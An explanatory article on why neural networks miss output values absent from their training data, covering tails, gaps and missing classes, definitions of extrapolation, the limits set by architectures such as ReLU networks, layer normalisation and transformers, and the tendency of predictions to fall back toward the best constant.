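# Why neural networks miss output values absent from their training data, and what rescaling the inputs changes

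## What it means for an output value to be absent from training

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, into a prediction. Training fits the weights to examples, each of which pairs an input with a target, the correct answer for that input. A loss, such as the squared difference between prediction and target, measures the error, and an optimisation procedure changes the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. Developers usually keep some examples out of training as validation data and compare models by their performance on them, called the validation score. The task is regression if the target is a number and classification if it is one of a fixed list of classes.

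An output value is absent from training if no training example has it as its target. Networks trained this way usually fail when the correct answer is an absent value, and how they fail depends on where the absent values lie relative to those seen in training.

Many networks consist of ReLU units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. A common score for regression is R², which is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the targets. A perfect model scores 1, a model that does as well as always guessing the mean of the targets scores 0, and a worse model scores below 0.

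### A sensor and a digit classifier

Suppose a sensor gives a reading x, and a network must predict y = 2x. The training readings run from 0 to 10, so the targets run from 0 to 20. The span from the smallest target to the largest is the training range. If the network is then tested on readings between 10 and 20, the correct outputs lie between 20 and 40. These are tail values, which are absent values above or below the training range.

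Nothing in the training data settles what the network should do there. Writing ReLU(z) for the output of a unit whose sum is z, the rule 2·ReLU(x) gives 30 at x = 15, which is correct. The rule 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10) gives 20 at x = 15 and at every other reading above 10. Both rules have zero loss on the training data, and both get an R² of 1 on any validation data with readings between 0 and 10. On the tail test the first still gets 1 and the second gets −3. (Targets spread evenly from 20 to 40 have a variance of 33.3, and a constant guess of 20 has a mean squared error of 133.3.)

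Whether a model can predict values above its training range also depends on the kind of model. *High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) includes a toy problem with the same layout, in which the test inputs and outputs both lie above the training ones. Ridge regression, which fits a straight line, predicted values above the training range, though not very accurately. Kernel ridge regression, whose predictions are local averages of training outputs, and XGBoost, which combines decision trees, predicted none above that range.

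A second version of the example removes values from the middle. The training targets run from 0 to 8 and from 12 to 20, and the test uses readings between 4 and 6, whose targets lie between 8 and 12. This is a gap, a range of absent values with trained values on both sides.

The third version is a classifier for handwritten digits. It has ten outputs, one for each digit, but the training set contains no image of a 3. The digit 3 is then a missing category, meaning a class that has an output in the network but never occurs as a correct label. (A classifier with no output for 3 has a different problem, since no setting of its weights could produce that answer.) A classifier treats its labels as names without a numerical order, so 2 and 4 don't surround 3 in the way that 8 and 12 surround 10, and the network has no neighbouring labels between which to interpolate.

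### Rare values, new inputs and new combinations

Absence from training is different from rarity, though people often confuse the two. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) divided target values into bins and called a bin many-shot if it had over 100 training examples, medium-shot with 20 to 100, few-shot with under 20 and zero-shot with none. They then removed certain ages from a set of face photographs and trained an ordinary image network to guess age. The mean error was 9.32 years for ages with training data, 16.13 in the gaps between those ages and 18.19 in the tails.

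Absent values do not always produce larger errors than rare ones. On the full dataset, the same kind of network was off by 26.33 years in the few-shot bins, which is worse than either figure for absent ages, although the comparison is loose because the ages differ. The better reason to distinguish the two is that the standard remedy for rarity, multiplying the loss on rare examples by a large weight, cannot be applied to a value with no examples, so the information has to come from somewhere else. When Yang and colleagues smoothed label counts and internal features across neighbouring ages, the errors fell to 13.71 years in the gaps and 17.02 in the tails, so neighbours do help, and more so where the network had them on both sides.

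Later work on imbalanced regression still notes the problem. *More Data or Better Algorithms* (2025) lists missing target values among the differences between regression and classification. But the field's usual reporting doesn't make the problem easy to study. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) describes the established practice as reporting separate errors for many-, medium- and few-shot regions, with no category for values that have no training examples.

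A new input doesn't necessarily have a new output value. Segal, Netanyahu and colleagues (2025), who predict the properties of materials and molecules in *Known Unknowns*, point out that "extrapolation" in their field can refer to either inputs or outputs. Training on metals and testing on ceramics is extrapolation in the inputs, but the ceramics may well have property values that many metals share. They add that this kind of test is often interpolation, because the new materials fall among the old ones once a model has represented them as lists of numbers. Their own experiments test extrapolation in the outputs by holding out the 5% of samples with the highest property values, and the comparison models rarely predicted anything beyond the training range. *Achieving Robust Extrapolation in Materials Property Prediction via Decoupled Transfer Learning* (2026) reports the same problem for a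 standard network trained end to end, but a model that learns its representation separately from the property does predict values well outside the range, so the failure is common in 2025 and 2026 results but not universal.

An output can also be a new combination of familiar values. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, trained more than 2,000 models to recover properties such as shape and size from images. In one split, the training images show small hearts and large squares, and the test images show large hearts and small squares. Other splits removed values from the middle or the end of a property's range. The models tended to answer with a value from the range they had trained on, and Segal and colleagues found the same pattern four years later in different data.

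These cases can be hard to tell apart in real data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviews a large test on record-breaking weather, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The test counted every land grid point where the weather broke the training-period record, including 162,751 heat records in 2020. Three AI models mostly beat the European weather centre's physics-based model across all weather but did worse than it on these records. They generally predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity.

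But a record at one place may be a value that the training data contains for another. Dubai's rainfall in 2024 was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data, and two AI models still forecast it up to eight days ahead. According to the review, *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes this to similar storms in other regions of the training set. In the terms above, Dubai was a new combination of a familiar place and an amount of rain seen elsewhere in training. A count of local records presumably mixes cases like this one with true tail values, so it can't be used to measure how well the models predict tail values alone.

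### When a new answer means a new input

If every input has exactly one correct answer, an output value absent from training can only belong to an input that was also absent. If the input had been in the training set, its target value would have been there too. Schott and colleagues designed their benchmark so that each image has exactly one correct answer. A fixed process turns the properties of an object into an image, and two different sets of properties never give the same image. Any image showing a size that is absent from the training images is therefore one the network has not processed before.

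A new input can have an output value that was present in training. Every ordinary test set for a digit classifier, for example, consists of new images with familiar labels. Similarly, if a network is trained on y = x² with inputs from 0 to 10, an input of −5 is new, but its output, 25, is also the output for 5. For y = 2x, a new input always has a new output, because each output comes from only one input. Rescaling can help when a new input has a familiar output, since the right rescaling can sometimes replace an unfamiliar problem with one the network already solves.

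The first implication requires a deterministic relation, and many relations are not deterministic. If the sensor is noisy, a reading of exactly 10 might come with a target of 19.8 in training and 20.3 in the test. The target 20.3 is then absent from training even though the input 10 is present. Weather is an extreme case, since small uncertainties about today's atmosphere grow into a wide spread of possible outcomes next week. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, use this to challenge the usual reading of the record-breaking results. A model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If we look only at the days that turned out to be extreme, even a perfect forecast of the average will have been too low, and the error grows as the chosen events get more extreme. Underprediction on records is therefore weak evidence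 that a model cannot extrapolate.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI systems that produce a range of forecasts instead of one. Over land in 2022, scored on all cases and not only on the records, these systems beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble on heat and cold beyond the local record at almost every lead time. For wind, their advantage faded at longer lead times and when the record was exceeded by more. The researchers stress that the ranking can depend on which dataset is used as the "true" weather. Still, the result is a counterexample to the claim that AI forecasts always lose their skill at the edge of the historical record.

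### The dispute over extrapolation in the inputs

Most definitions of extrapolation are based on the inputs. In the simplest, used by Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences*, a test point counts as extrapolation if at least one of its features falls outside the range of that feature's values in the training data.

A tighter boundary is the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points, with weights that are never negative and sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the shape a rubber band makes around the points. If the training points are (0,0), (10,0) and (0,10), then (9,9) is inside the box but outside the hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) adopted the hull definition and pointed out that, under this definition, even a test set from the same source as the training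 set requires extrapolation when the data has high intrinsic dimension. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) later divided the points outside the hull into two groups, keeping "extrapolation" for those on the line, plane or higher-dimensional flat surface that the training points span and using "hyperpolation" for those off it.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, used this awkward consequence to argue against the definition. They cite a theorem about N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull of the others goes to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, that threshold is about 11 trillion points, and a small photograph has thousands of dimensions. The figure is only a guide, because the theorem concerns a limit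 and an idealised cloud of points, but their experiments on real images agree with it. They took 512-number representations of images, some from a standard image network and some from random projections, and kept 10, 20 or 30 of the numbers. The share of test images inside the hull of the training images was between 81% and 95% with 10 numbers, and between 0% and 22% with 30. Networks do very well on such test images, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a network will fail, and they called for a better geometric definition.

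Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the geometric result but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. He trained a second network to compress the activity of an image classifier's last hidden layer and reconstruct it. Four or eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifier's accuracy, and in that small space most test images were inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had anticipated something like this, and showed that a one-dimensional curve can wind through so many dimensions that new points on it nearly always fall outside the hull. Their result holds when position is measured in the surrounding space, whereas Bonnasse-Gahot measures it along the curve. Hull membership therefore depends on the choice of coordinates, which makes it a poor guide to when a network will fail. Bonnasse-Gahot more or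 less grants this, since he found that closeness to training examples tracked accuracy better than hull membership did.

Extrapolation can also be defined statistically, without hulls. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) define it as drawing conclusions about inputs outside the support, roughly the region where the data source can produce inputs at all. They note that this requires extra assumptions about how the function continues. The definitions differ on the sensor's gap. A reading of 5 is inside the box and the hull, because training readings lie on both sides of it, but it is outside the support.

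### Why a definition on outputs is easier to use

The target in a regression task is usually a single number, so the convex hull of the training targets is the interval from the smallest to the largest, however many dimensions the inputs have. If N training targets and one new target come independently from the same continuous distribution, each of the N + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, and likewise the smallest. The new target therefore falls outside the training range with probability 2/(N + 1), or about one in 25,000 for 50,000 training examples. If targets outside this range are common in a test set, the test data almost certainly come from a different distribution. For inputs, *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that every test image of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images, lies outside the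 hull of the training images, so being outside that hull doesn't distinguish hard test images from easy ones.

For a linear relation, the two views partly agree. If an input is a weighted average of training inputs, its target is the same weighted average of their targets and so lies within the training range. An input whose target is outside that range must therefore lie outside the convex hull of the training inputs. This can fail when the relation is curved. Suppose y is the product of two readings, and the training set contains only cases where one reading is zero and the other is between 0 and 10. Every training target is 0, but the point (4, 4), which lies inside the hull, has a target of 16.

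The output definition also has limitations. With a continuous target, almost every exact number is absent from any finite training set, so a gap can only be defined relative to the smallest difference that matters. Yang and colleagues used bins of one year for ages and 0.1 for sentence-similarity scores, so a gap is a run of empty bins. The definition also works best when there is one number to predict. A weather model outputs a whole map, and for maps the dimension problem returns unless one looks at a single variable at a single place. The record-breaking studies do this, which is why Dubai's rain could be unprecedented locally but similar to rain in the model's training data.

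## What a network's architecture allows beyond the training range

A network may miss a value absent from its training data because no setting of its weights produces that value, or because training led to weights that don't. The architecture, meaning the kinds of units in a network and the connections between them, determines the set of functions the network could compute, and training determines which one it does compute. The same architecture can compute both rules for the sensor, 2·ReLU(x) and 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − 10), and both fit the training data. For inputs above 10, however, the first rule's output rises beyond the training range, while the second's stays at 20, the top of that range.

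### Limits set by the last unit

A regression network usually ends in a linear unit, which multiplies each number from the last hidden layer by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. This unit doesn't itself limit how large the output can be. A sigmoid unit passes its sum z through 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which always lies between 0 and 1, so developers who use one to end a regression network multiply its output by a constant to cover the range of the targets. If that constant is 20, the sensor network can output anything between 0 and 20 but can't output 30, whatever its weights. A constant of 50 would make 30 possible, but the training data would still contain no example of an input whose correct output is 30.

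Some regression networks divide the output range into bins and output a probability for each bin. Suppose the sensor network has twenty bins of width 1, with centres from 0.5 to 19.5. Its prediction may be the centre of the most probable bin or the average of all the centres weighted by their probabilities. Either way, the prediction lies between 0.5 and 19.5. Extra bins from 20 to 40 would have no training examples, so they would be missing categories.

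A network with a linear last unit can still have a ceiling on its output if the units before it have one. Sigmoid hidden units output numbers between 0 and 1, so a weighted sum of them plus a constant can't exceed that constant plus all the positive weights. This ceiling need not match the largest training target. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a network with 64 sigmoid hidden units and a linear output on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, where the largest target is 9. Beyond the data, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, proved that when a network has one input and sigmoid or tanh units (tanh is a similar S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1), its output approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training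 interval on either side.

### Why a ReLU network continues in a straight line

The output of a ReLU unit has no upper limit, and a network of these units behaves very differently far from its training data. If the input moves away from the origin in a fixed direction v, it can be written as t·v, with t growing. A unit in the first hidden layer computes ReLU(w·x + c), where x is the input, w is the unit's weight vector and c is its bias. Along this path, the sum inside the ReLU is (w·v)t + c, which is linear in t and so changes sign at most once. After that, the unit's output either stays at zero or grows at a constant rate.

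A layer has finitely many units, so beyond some last switching point every output of the layer is a straight line in t. The next layer adds these lines together, which gives another straight line, so each of its units can switch at most once more. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the output of any ReLU network, trained or not, is a straight line in t beyond some finite distance.

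This argument doesn't show how far away the last switch is or what slope remains after it. The network could follow a curve far past the data before straightening out. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for ReLU networks with two layers of weights and squared loss. They assumed idealised training, in which an infinitely wide network starts from random weights of a suitable size and is trained by gradient descent, the usual optimisation procedure, in infinitesimally small steps. Moving a further h from t·v in the same direction changes the prediction by an amount that approaches β·h as t grows, where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. The slope comes within ε of β once t is of the order of 1/ε, so ten times the precision requires roughly ten times the distance.

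The straightening is much faster in practice. In 2020, Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with varied depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions outside the training data always had an R² above 0.99. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) extends the theorem to fully connected networks of any depth, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before.

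The accuracy of the straight line depends on the target. Suppose a ReLU network trained on readings from 0 to 10 keeps the slope it had near 10. For y = 2x, its output at x = 10 is 20 and its slope is 2, so at x = 20 it predicts 20 + 2 × 10 = 40, which is correct. For y = x², its output at x = 10 is 100 and its slope is about 20, so at x = 20 it predicts about 100 + 20 × 10 = 300, but the correct answer is 400. The line 20x − 100 differs from x² by (x − 10)², so the error grows from 100 at x = 20 to 8,100 at x = 100. The prediction of 300 is three times the largest training target, so the network can output values beyond the training range, but here they are wrong.

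Even for y = 2x, the answer of 40 is expected but not guaranteed. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network recovers a linear target everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they cover every direction from the origin. With a single sensor, the inputs must include both positive and negative readings, but the range from 0 to 10 has no negative ones. In their experiments, errors outside the training data became much larger when they restricted some inputs to one sign or held one input fixed.

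Their networks failed to extrapolate targets including quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. With suitable training settings, they did extrapolate the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along any ray from the origin. Rocha and colleagues use the one-dimensional version, |x|, to separate two conditions for success: the architecture must be able to represent the target exactly, and the training data must determine which representable function is correct. When the training interval surrounds zero, the data covers the corner of |x| and part of both arms, and a ReLU network extrapolates with almost no error. A ReLU network can also represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training data that covers only three of them doesn't determine where the other forty-seven are.

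Smoother units don't necessarily help a network extrapolate. GELU, a rounded version of ReLU that is common in language models, rises on one side and is nearly flat on the other. A network that fits x² generally needs some units that rise to the right and others that rise to the left, so its output doesn't flatten on one side as a single unit's does. The GELU network that Rocha and colleagues examined had 34 units with positive input weights and 30 with negative ones, and its output grew along nearly straight lines in both directions. At x = 200 it predicted about 1,100, while the correct answer was 40,000.

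An architecture can also have the right curve built in. Wu and colleagues showed that networks that multiply the outputs of layers together extrapolate as polynomials instead of straight lines. They also state that a network with one such multiplication recovers any quadratic target exactly if the training inputs include a unit step each way along every axis. That can't be true of all quadratics, because the product x₁x₂ is zero at every one of those points, but the idea works for a single input. In 2020, Xu and colleagues had found something similar with graph neural networks, which process objects and the links between them. These extrapolated well on tasks such as finding shortest paths when the researchers built the task's non-linear step into the architecture or the inputs, so that the network only had to learn the linear steps. For y = x², that could be as simple as supplying x² as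 an input, though someone has to know that the square is the relevant quantity.

### How one normalised layer bounds the output

Layer normalisation takes the activations of one layer for one example, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the layer has n units, the n resulting numbers have squares that add up to n, however large the input was. Normalising the network's inputs is a different operation with different effects. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) showed in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that adding layer normalisation once, at any depth in a fully connected network, changes how the trained network behaves far from its training data.

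Their proof uses the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which also lies behind the straight-line theorem. The kernel Θ(x, x′) measures how much a small training step on the example x′ changes the prediction at x. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. In the limit of infinite width and tiny steps it stays fixed, and one can then write down what the fully trained network will predict, averaged over its random starting weights:

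f(x) = a₁Θ(x, x₁) + a₂Θ(x, x₂) + … + a_NΘ(x, x_N)

Here x₁ to x_N are the training inputs, and the coefficients a₁ to a_N make f match every training target. The input x appears only inside the kernel, so the network's output far from the data depends on how the kernel behaves when x is large.

Without layer normalisation, the kernel of a ReLU network grows roughly in proportion to the size of x, so the prediction grows too unless the terms of the sum cancel. Ziomek and colleagues proved that if every pair of training inputs forms an angle of less than 90 degrees, some targets make the prediction grow without limit in at least one direction. Positive readings from a single sensor meet this condition because they all point the same way. Inputs with thousands of dimensions rarely meet it, since most pairs are nearly at right angles, and predictions on such inputs often drift toward a constant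 instead.

With layer normalisation, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C. For any kernel, |Θ(x, x′)| ≤ √(Θ(x, x)·Θ(x′, x′)), so each term in the prediction's sum is at most C times the size of its coefficient. The coefficients don't depend on x, so one bound on the prediction holds for every input.

Standard kernel arguments put that limit at M·√(CN/λ), where M is the size of the largest training target, N is the number of training examples, and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the table of kernel values between training inputs. (The paper prints M under the square root, which can't be right in general, because multiplying every target by 100 also multiplies every prediction by 100.) Since λ is never larger than C, the limit is at least √N times the largest target, or at least 100 times with 10,000 examples. The theorem therefore rules out unlimited growth but doesn't confine predictions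 to the training range, and it gives little indication of where they will level off.

If the whole signal passes through the normalised layer, a network with fixed weights has a limit on its output, which can be shown without kernel theory. The layer's outputs have a fixed overall size, so finite weights can't make the network's output arbitrarily large. But larger weights raise the limit, and Ziomek and colleagues proved that no single limit holds for all the weights that minimise the training loss. Their theorem therefore depends on which of those weights gradient descent reaches.

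Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory on small networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, trained on a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Without normalisation, the networks continued the trend at the edge of the data. With a normalisation layer, wherever it was placed, the predictions soon levelled off. This made the predictions worse on the straight line, and the researchers state that a stable prediction need not be correct. They say a user might not want the layer when the goal is to continue a linear trend.

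### Ceilings in transformers

One normalised layer is not always enough to limit the output of a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Each block of a transformer adds the result of its computation to its input, so the original signal also bypasses the computation. Many transformers normalise only the copy that enters the computation, so if the signal doubles, the copy that bypasses it stays doubled. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) proves that normalisation inside the blocks does not by itself limit what reaches the output, but that normalisation just before the final readout does. For example, if the readout takes 256 normalised numbers and its weight vector has length 0.8, its answer can't exceed √256 × 0.8 = 12.8, plus its constant.

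This is consistent with the main theorem of Ziomek and colleagues, which covers fully connected networks without such bypasses. They extend it to other architectures only under certain conditions, such as a linear layer followed by layer normalisation at the start.

Trained transformers do have such ceilings. *Re-examining learning linear functions in context* (2024) describes models that receive several examples of a linear function as input and must predict its value at a new point. Every model had "boundary values" that its predictions never exceeded, about ±13.7 for a larger model and ±12 for a smaller one. These limits changed with the range of the training distribution, and the paper attributes them to the largest and smallest values in the training data. The 2025 result explains why a ceiling exists, and training presumably determines its height through the readout weights.

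### The test on large proteins

Ziomek and colleagues also tested layer normalisation on a public dataset of 45,730 protein examples. Each example has nine physical and chemical properties as inputs, and the target is a root-mean-square deviation of atomic distances, which reflects how similar structures are. The researchers trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, validated on the other 10%, and tested on all the larger proteins.

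| Model | R², smaller proteins | R², larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with layer normalisation | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Standard network | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The models had nearly the same validation scores on smaller proteins, and the one that did worst on larger proteins scored slightly better than the others. The standard network made more extreme predictions on the larger proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area, which fits the theory.

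But the proteins were split by surface area, which is an input, rather than by the target. A large protein can have the same deviation as many small ones, so the improvement to 0.50 may come entirely from target values that were present in training. The test shows that the layer helps with unfamiliar inputs, but not whether it helps with absent target values. A limit on the output also can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs of boosted trees are limited too and they scored lowest. A second experiment, on estimating age from photographs of people from an ethnic category held out of training, also favoured layer normalisation, but it too changed the inputs.

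### How trees and kernels compare

Boosted trees and kernel methods are common alternatives to neural networks, and their limits are easier to work out. A decision tree splits the inputs at thresholds and gives every input in the same final group the same answer. If the highest threshold on the sensor is 9.8, a reading of 20 gets the same prediction as a reading of 10. Kernel ridge regression uses a sum of the same form as the one above, but the user chooses a simpler kernel. The Laplacian kernel, e^(−|x − x′|/ℓ), shrinks as the distance between two inputs grows, at a rate set by the length ℓ. Above the largest training reading, increasing the reading by s multiplies every term by e^(−s/ℓ), so the prediction decays toward zero.

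The following predictions at x = 20 are idealised, and assume noise-free training readings spread evenly from 0 to 10.

| Model | y = 2x | y = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 40 | 400 |
| ReLU network that keeps its last slope | 40 | 300 |
| Straight line fitted to all the data (ridge regression with a tiny penalty) | 40 | 183 |
| Boosted trees | about 20 | about 100 |
| Kernel ridge regression, Laplacian kernel with ℓ = 5 | about 3 | about 14 |

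*High-Tc superconductor candidates proposed by machine learning* (2024) compares tree models, a kernel method and ridge regression on two toy problems. On noisy data from y = 2x, only ridge regression predicted values outside the training range, although the trees and the kernel method fitted the training data better. On y = 0.2(x − 5)², the trees and the kernel method again fitted the training data well but never predicted a value above the training maximum. Ridge regression did, but it was inaccurate both inside and outside the training data.

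Some kernel methods and boosted trees can predict values outside the range of their training targets, so the paper's explanation that kernel methods and trees return weighted averages of those targets is too general. The weights in kernel ridge regression can be negative, and with a kernel that grows with the input, such as the neural tangent kernel of a plain ReLU network, the predictions can grow without limit. Boosted trees add up corrections instead of averaging, so they can exceed the training range when a test input combines familiar feature values in a new way. Suppose the targets are 0 at (0, 0) and 10 at both (10, 0) and (0, 10). Boosted trees with one split each learn to add 10 for each feature that is large, and predict about 20 at (10, 10).

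The same paper also shows the risk of a model that can easily predict values outside its training range. The goal was to find materials that conduct electricity without resistance at high temperatures. One model was trained on materials with critical temperatures, below which resistance disappears, from 0 to 135 kelvin. For each candidate, it fitted a separate ridge regression to the ten nearest training materials. Its highest prediction was 316 kelvin, for LiCuF₄, and the researchers knew of no experiment that had tested this prediction. The method also takes the absolute value of each prediction to avoid negative temperatures, so a large negative extrapolation would become a very high critical temperature.

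### Whether networks can extrapolate at all

The universal approximation theorem doesn't establish that a trained network will extrapolate, though people sometimes cite it as support for that view. It states that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region, and any tolerance, some network stays within that tolerance of the function throughout the region. On the region from 0 to 20, for example, one network approximates x² throughout, while another approximates x² up to 10 and returns roughly 100 from there on. Training data that stops at 10 doesn't favour either network, so the choice between them depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

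Another defence applies the theorem to the procedure for extrapolating from examples. A network that takes a set of examples as part of its input has to approximate that procedure, and it could learn to do so well from many practice problems. The transformers with boundary values learned roughly this kind of task, but they still couldn't give answers beyond a fixed limit. This evidence from particular models doesn't prove that the approach must fail, but it shows that the problem can recur, since the practice problems also cover a limited range.

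Rocha and colleagues make the strongest case against standard networks, arguing that a model extrapolates only if it computes a function of the same form as the process behind the data. By this argument, a ReLU network can extrapolate only functions made of straight or flat pieces, which excludes most laws of physics. Their best evidence is that these networks extrapolate |x| but not x². They would expect failures on both if the cause were too little data or poor optimisation. They limit their claim about unbounded errors to regression networks without normalisation.

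Extrapolation has no unique answer without further assumptions, so Dakhmouche and Gorji assume that simpler functions are more likely, measuring simplicity by the differential equation a function satisfies. They argue that standard networks extrapolate poorly because their building blocks are too similar, and they propose combining subnetworks of different depths. This cut the mean squared error outside the training data from 1.172 to 0.082 on a sine wave, but raised it from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the tanh function. On electricity data, the improvement ranged from about 23% to about 1%, depending on the test window. The new network still consists of sigmoid units, so by their own theorem it also approaches a constant eventually, and it can only do better than a standard network before that happens.

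In *Into the Danger Zone*, Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026) study how far beyond its training data a network can go before it fails. Older guarantees bound the error outside the data by the error inside plus a penalty for the distance between the two distributions, and more data never removes that penalty. Adcock and colleagues instead assume that the target is holomorphic, meaning it extends smoothly to complex numbers and equals a power series around every point. They prove that if the training inputs fill a box, the error over a larger box shrinks toward zero as the number of noise-free examples m grows, roughly as m^(1 − 1/p), where p lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for smoother targets. The size of the larger box depends on how smooth the target is, and with many input variables the box can be very wide in the directions where the target is smoothest.

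The function 1/(1 + x²) shows where the limit comes from. It is smooth for every real number but becomes infinite at the imaginary number i. According to an earlier result that Adcock and colleagues build on, polynomials fitted on the interval from −1 to 1 can extrapolate a function up to a distance set by how far it stays well behaved in the complex plane. That distance is √2, or about 1.41, for 1/(1 + x²), while x² has no such limit because it is well behaved everywhere.

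These results are compatible with the critics' theorems, because a tanh network can follow a curve across a limited region and still flatten out further away. The guarantee covers only that region, and it applies to tanh networks that Adcock and colleagues designed to imitate polynomials. They acknowledge that these networks are fairly different from the ones people normally use and do no better than polynomials. The remaining disagreement is about what ordinary training achieves, and the evidence on that is mixed. When Adcock and colleagues trained a fully connected network on a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, its error outside the training region kept falling with more data, though more slowly than the error inside.

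Small errors also grow with distance from the training range. If the training readings, which run from 0 to 10, are rescaled to run from −1 to 1, a sensor reading of 20 becomes 3. Two quadratics that differ slightly over the training readings can differ there by about 30 times as much, and two polynomials of degree five by about 5,700 times as much. A more flexible model may therefore follow the true curve more closely between 0 and 10 and still give a far worse answer at 20.

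## Why predictions fall back toward familiar values

A ReLU network's output has no upper limit, but in tests on images and molecules, trained networks rarely predict values far outside the range in their training data. Their predictions tend to stop near the edge of that range or move back toward its middle. The usual explanation starts from the output a network would give if it had no information about the input.

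### The best constant prediction

The best constant prediction is the output that minimises the average training loss when a network must give the same output for every input. It depends on the training targets and the loss function, but not on the inputs or the architecture.

For squared error, let the training targets be y₁ to y_N, with mean ȳ. The average loss of a constant c is

((c − y₁)² + … + (c − y_N)²)/N = (c − ȳ)² + variance of the targets

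The variance doesn't depend on c, so the loss is smallest at c = ȳ, the mean. If the sensor's training targets are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the best constant prediction is 10. In the tail test, the correct answers run from 20 to 40, so a prediction of 10 is too low by 10 to 30. Its R² there is −12, much worse than the −3 for a rule that stays at 20. The best constant is also 10 when the training targets run from 0 to 8 and from 12 to 20, but 10 is in the middle of that gap, so it is off by at most 2 for targets in the gap.

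A classifier outputs a probability for each class, and the cross-entropy loss on one example is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. Let p_k be the fraction of training examples in class k, and let q_k be the probability that a constant prediction gives to that class. The average loss, summed over the classes, is

−Σ p_k log q_k = −Σ p_k log p_k + Σ p_k log(p_k/q_k)

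The first sum on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p and is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. The best constant prediction is therefore the set of label frequencies. For a digit classifier trained on equal numbers of every digit except 3, this prediction gives the digit 3 a probability of zero and each of the other nine digits a probability of 1/9.

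Some regression networks predict a spread as well as a value, and train with a loss (the Gaussian negative log-likelihood) that penalises errors more heavily when the predicted spread is small. The constant output that minimises this loss is the mean and standard deviation of all the training targets. This standard deviation is usually much larger than the spread a good network predicts for a familiar input.

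### How unfamiliar inputs move predictions

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) proposed that when inputs consist of many numbers and become less like the training data, predictions tend toward the best constant, which they call the optimal constant solution. They trained convolutional networks on images and a small transformer on text. Their eight datasets included photographs of objects, skin lesions and faces, as well as Amazon reviews. The test inputs were noisy or blurred versions of the images, drawings of the same kinds of object, lesions from patients in other countries, and reviews by other customers.

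For images, a simple linear classifier measured how unfamiliar each test set was. It was trained to tell training images from test images using features from an existing image network. The score was the average probability it gave to "test set" for test images, which is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The measure of how far predictions were from the best constant was the Kullback–Leibler divergence for the cross-entropy and Gaussian losses and the mean squared difference for squared error.

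In these 2023 experiments, test sets with higher scores generally had predictions closer to the best constant, under all three losses and for both images and text. In the networks trained with the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew as the inputs became less familiar, so the outputs were not simply shrinking toward zero. Shrinkage could still explain the classifiers' predictions, since a classifier whose outputs are all equal gives every class the same probability.

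The measurements have some weaknesses. A test set containing only one narrow kind of training image would get a high score because it is easy to separate from the full training set, but a network would probably do well on it. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues increased the difference between the sets by keeping only test reviews that a model had misclassified. Wrong predictions are often less confident than right ones, so this selection could itself have moved the average prediction toward the constant.

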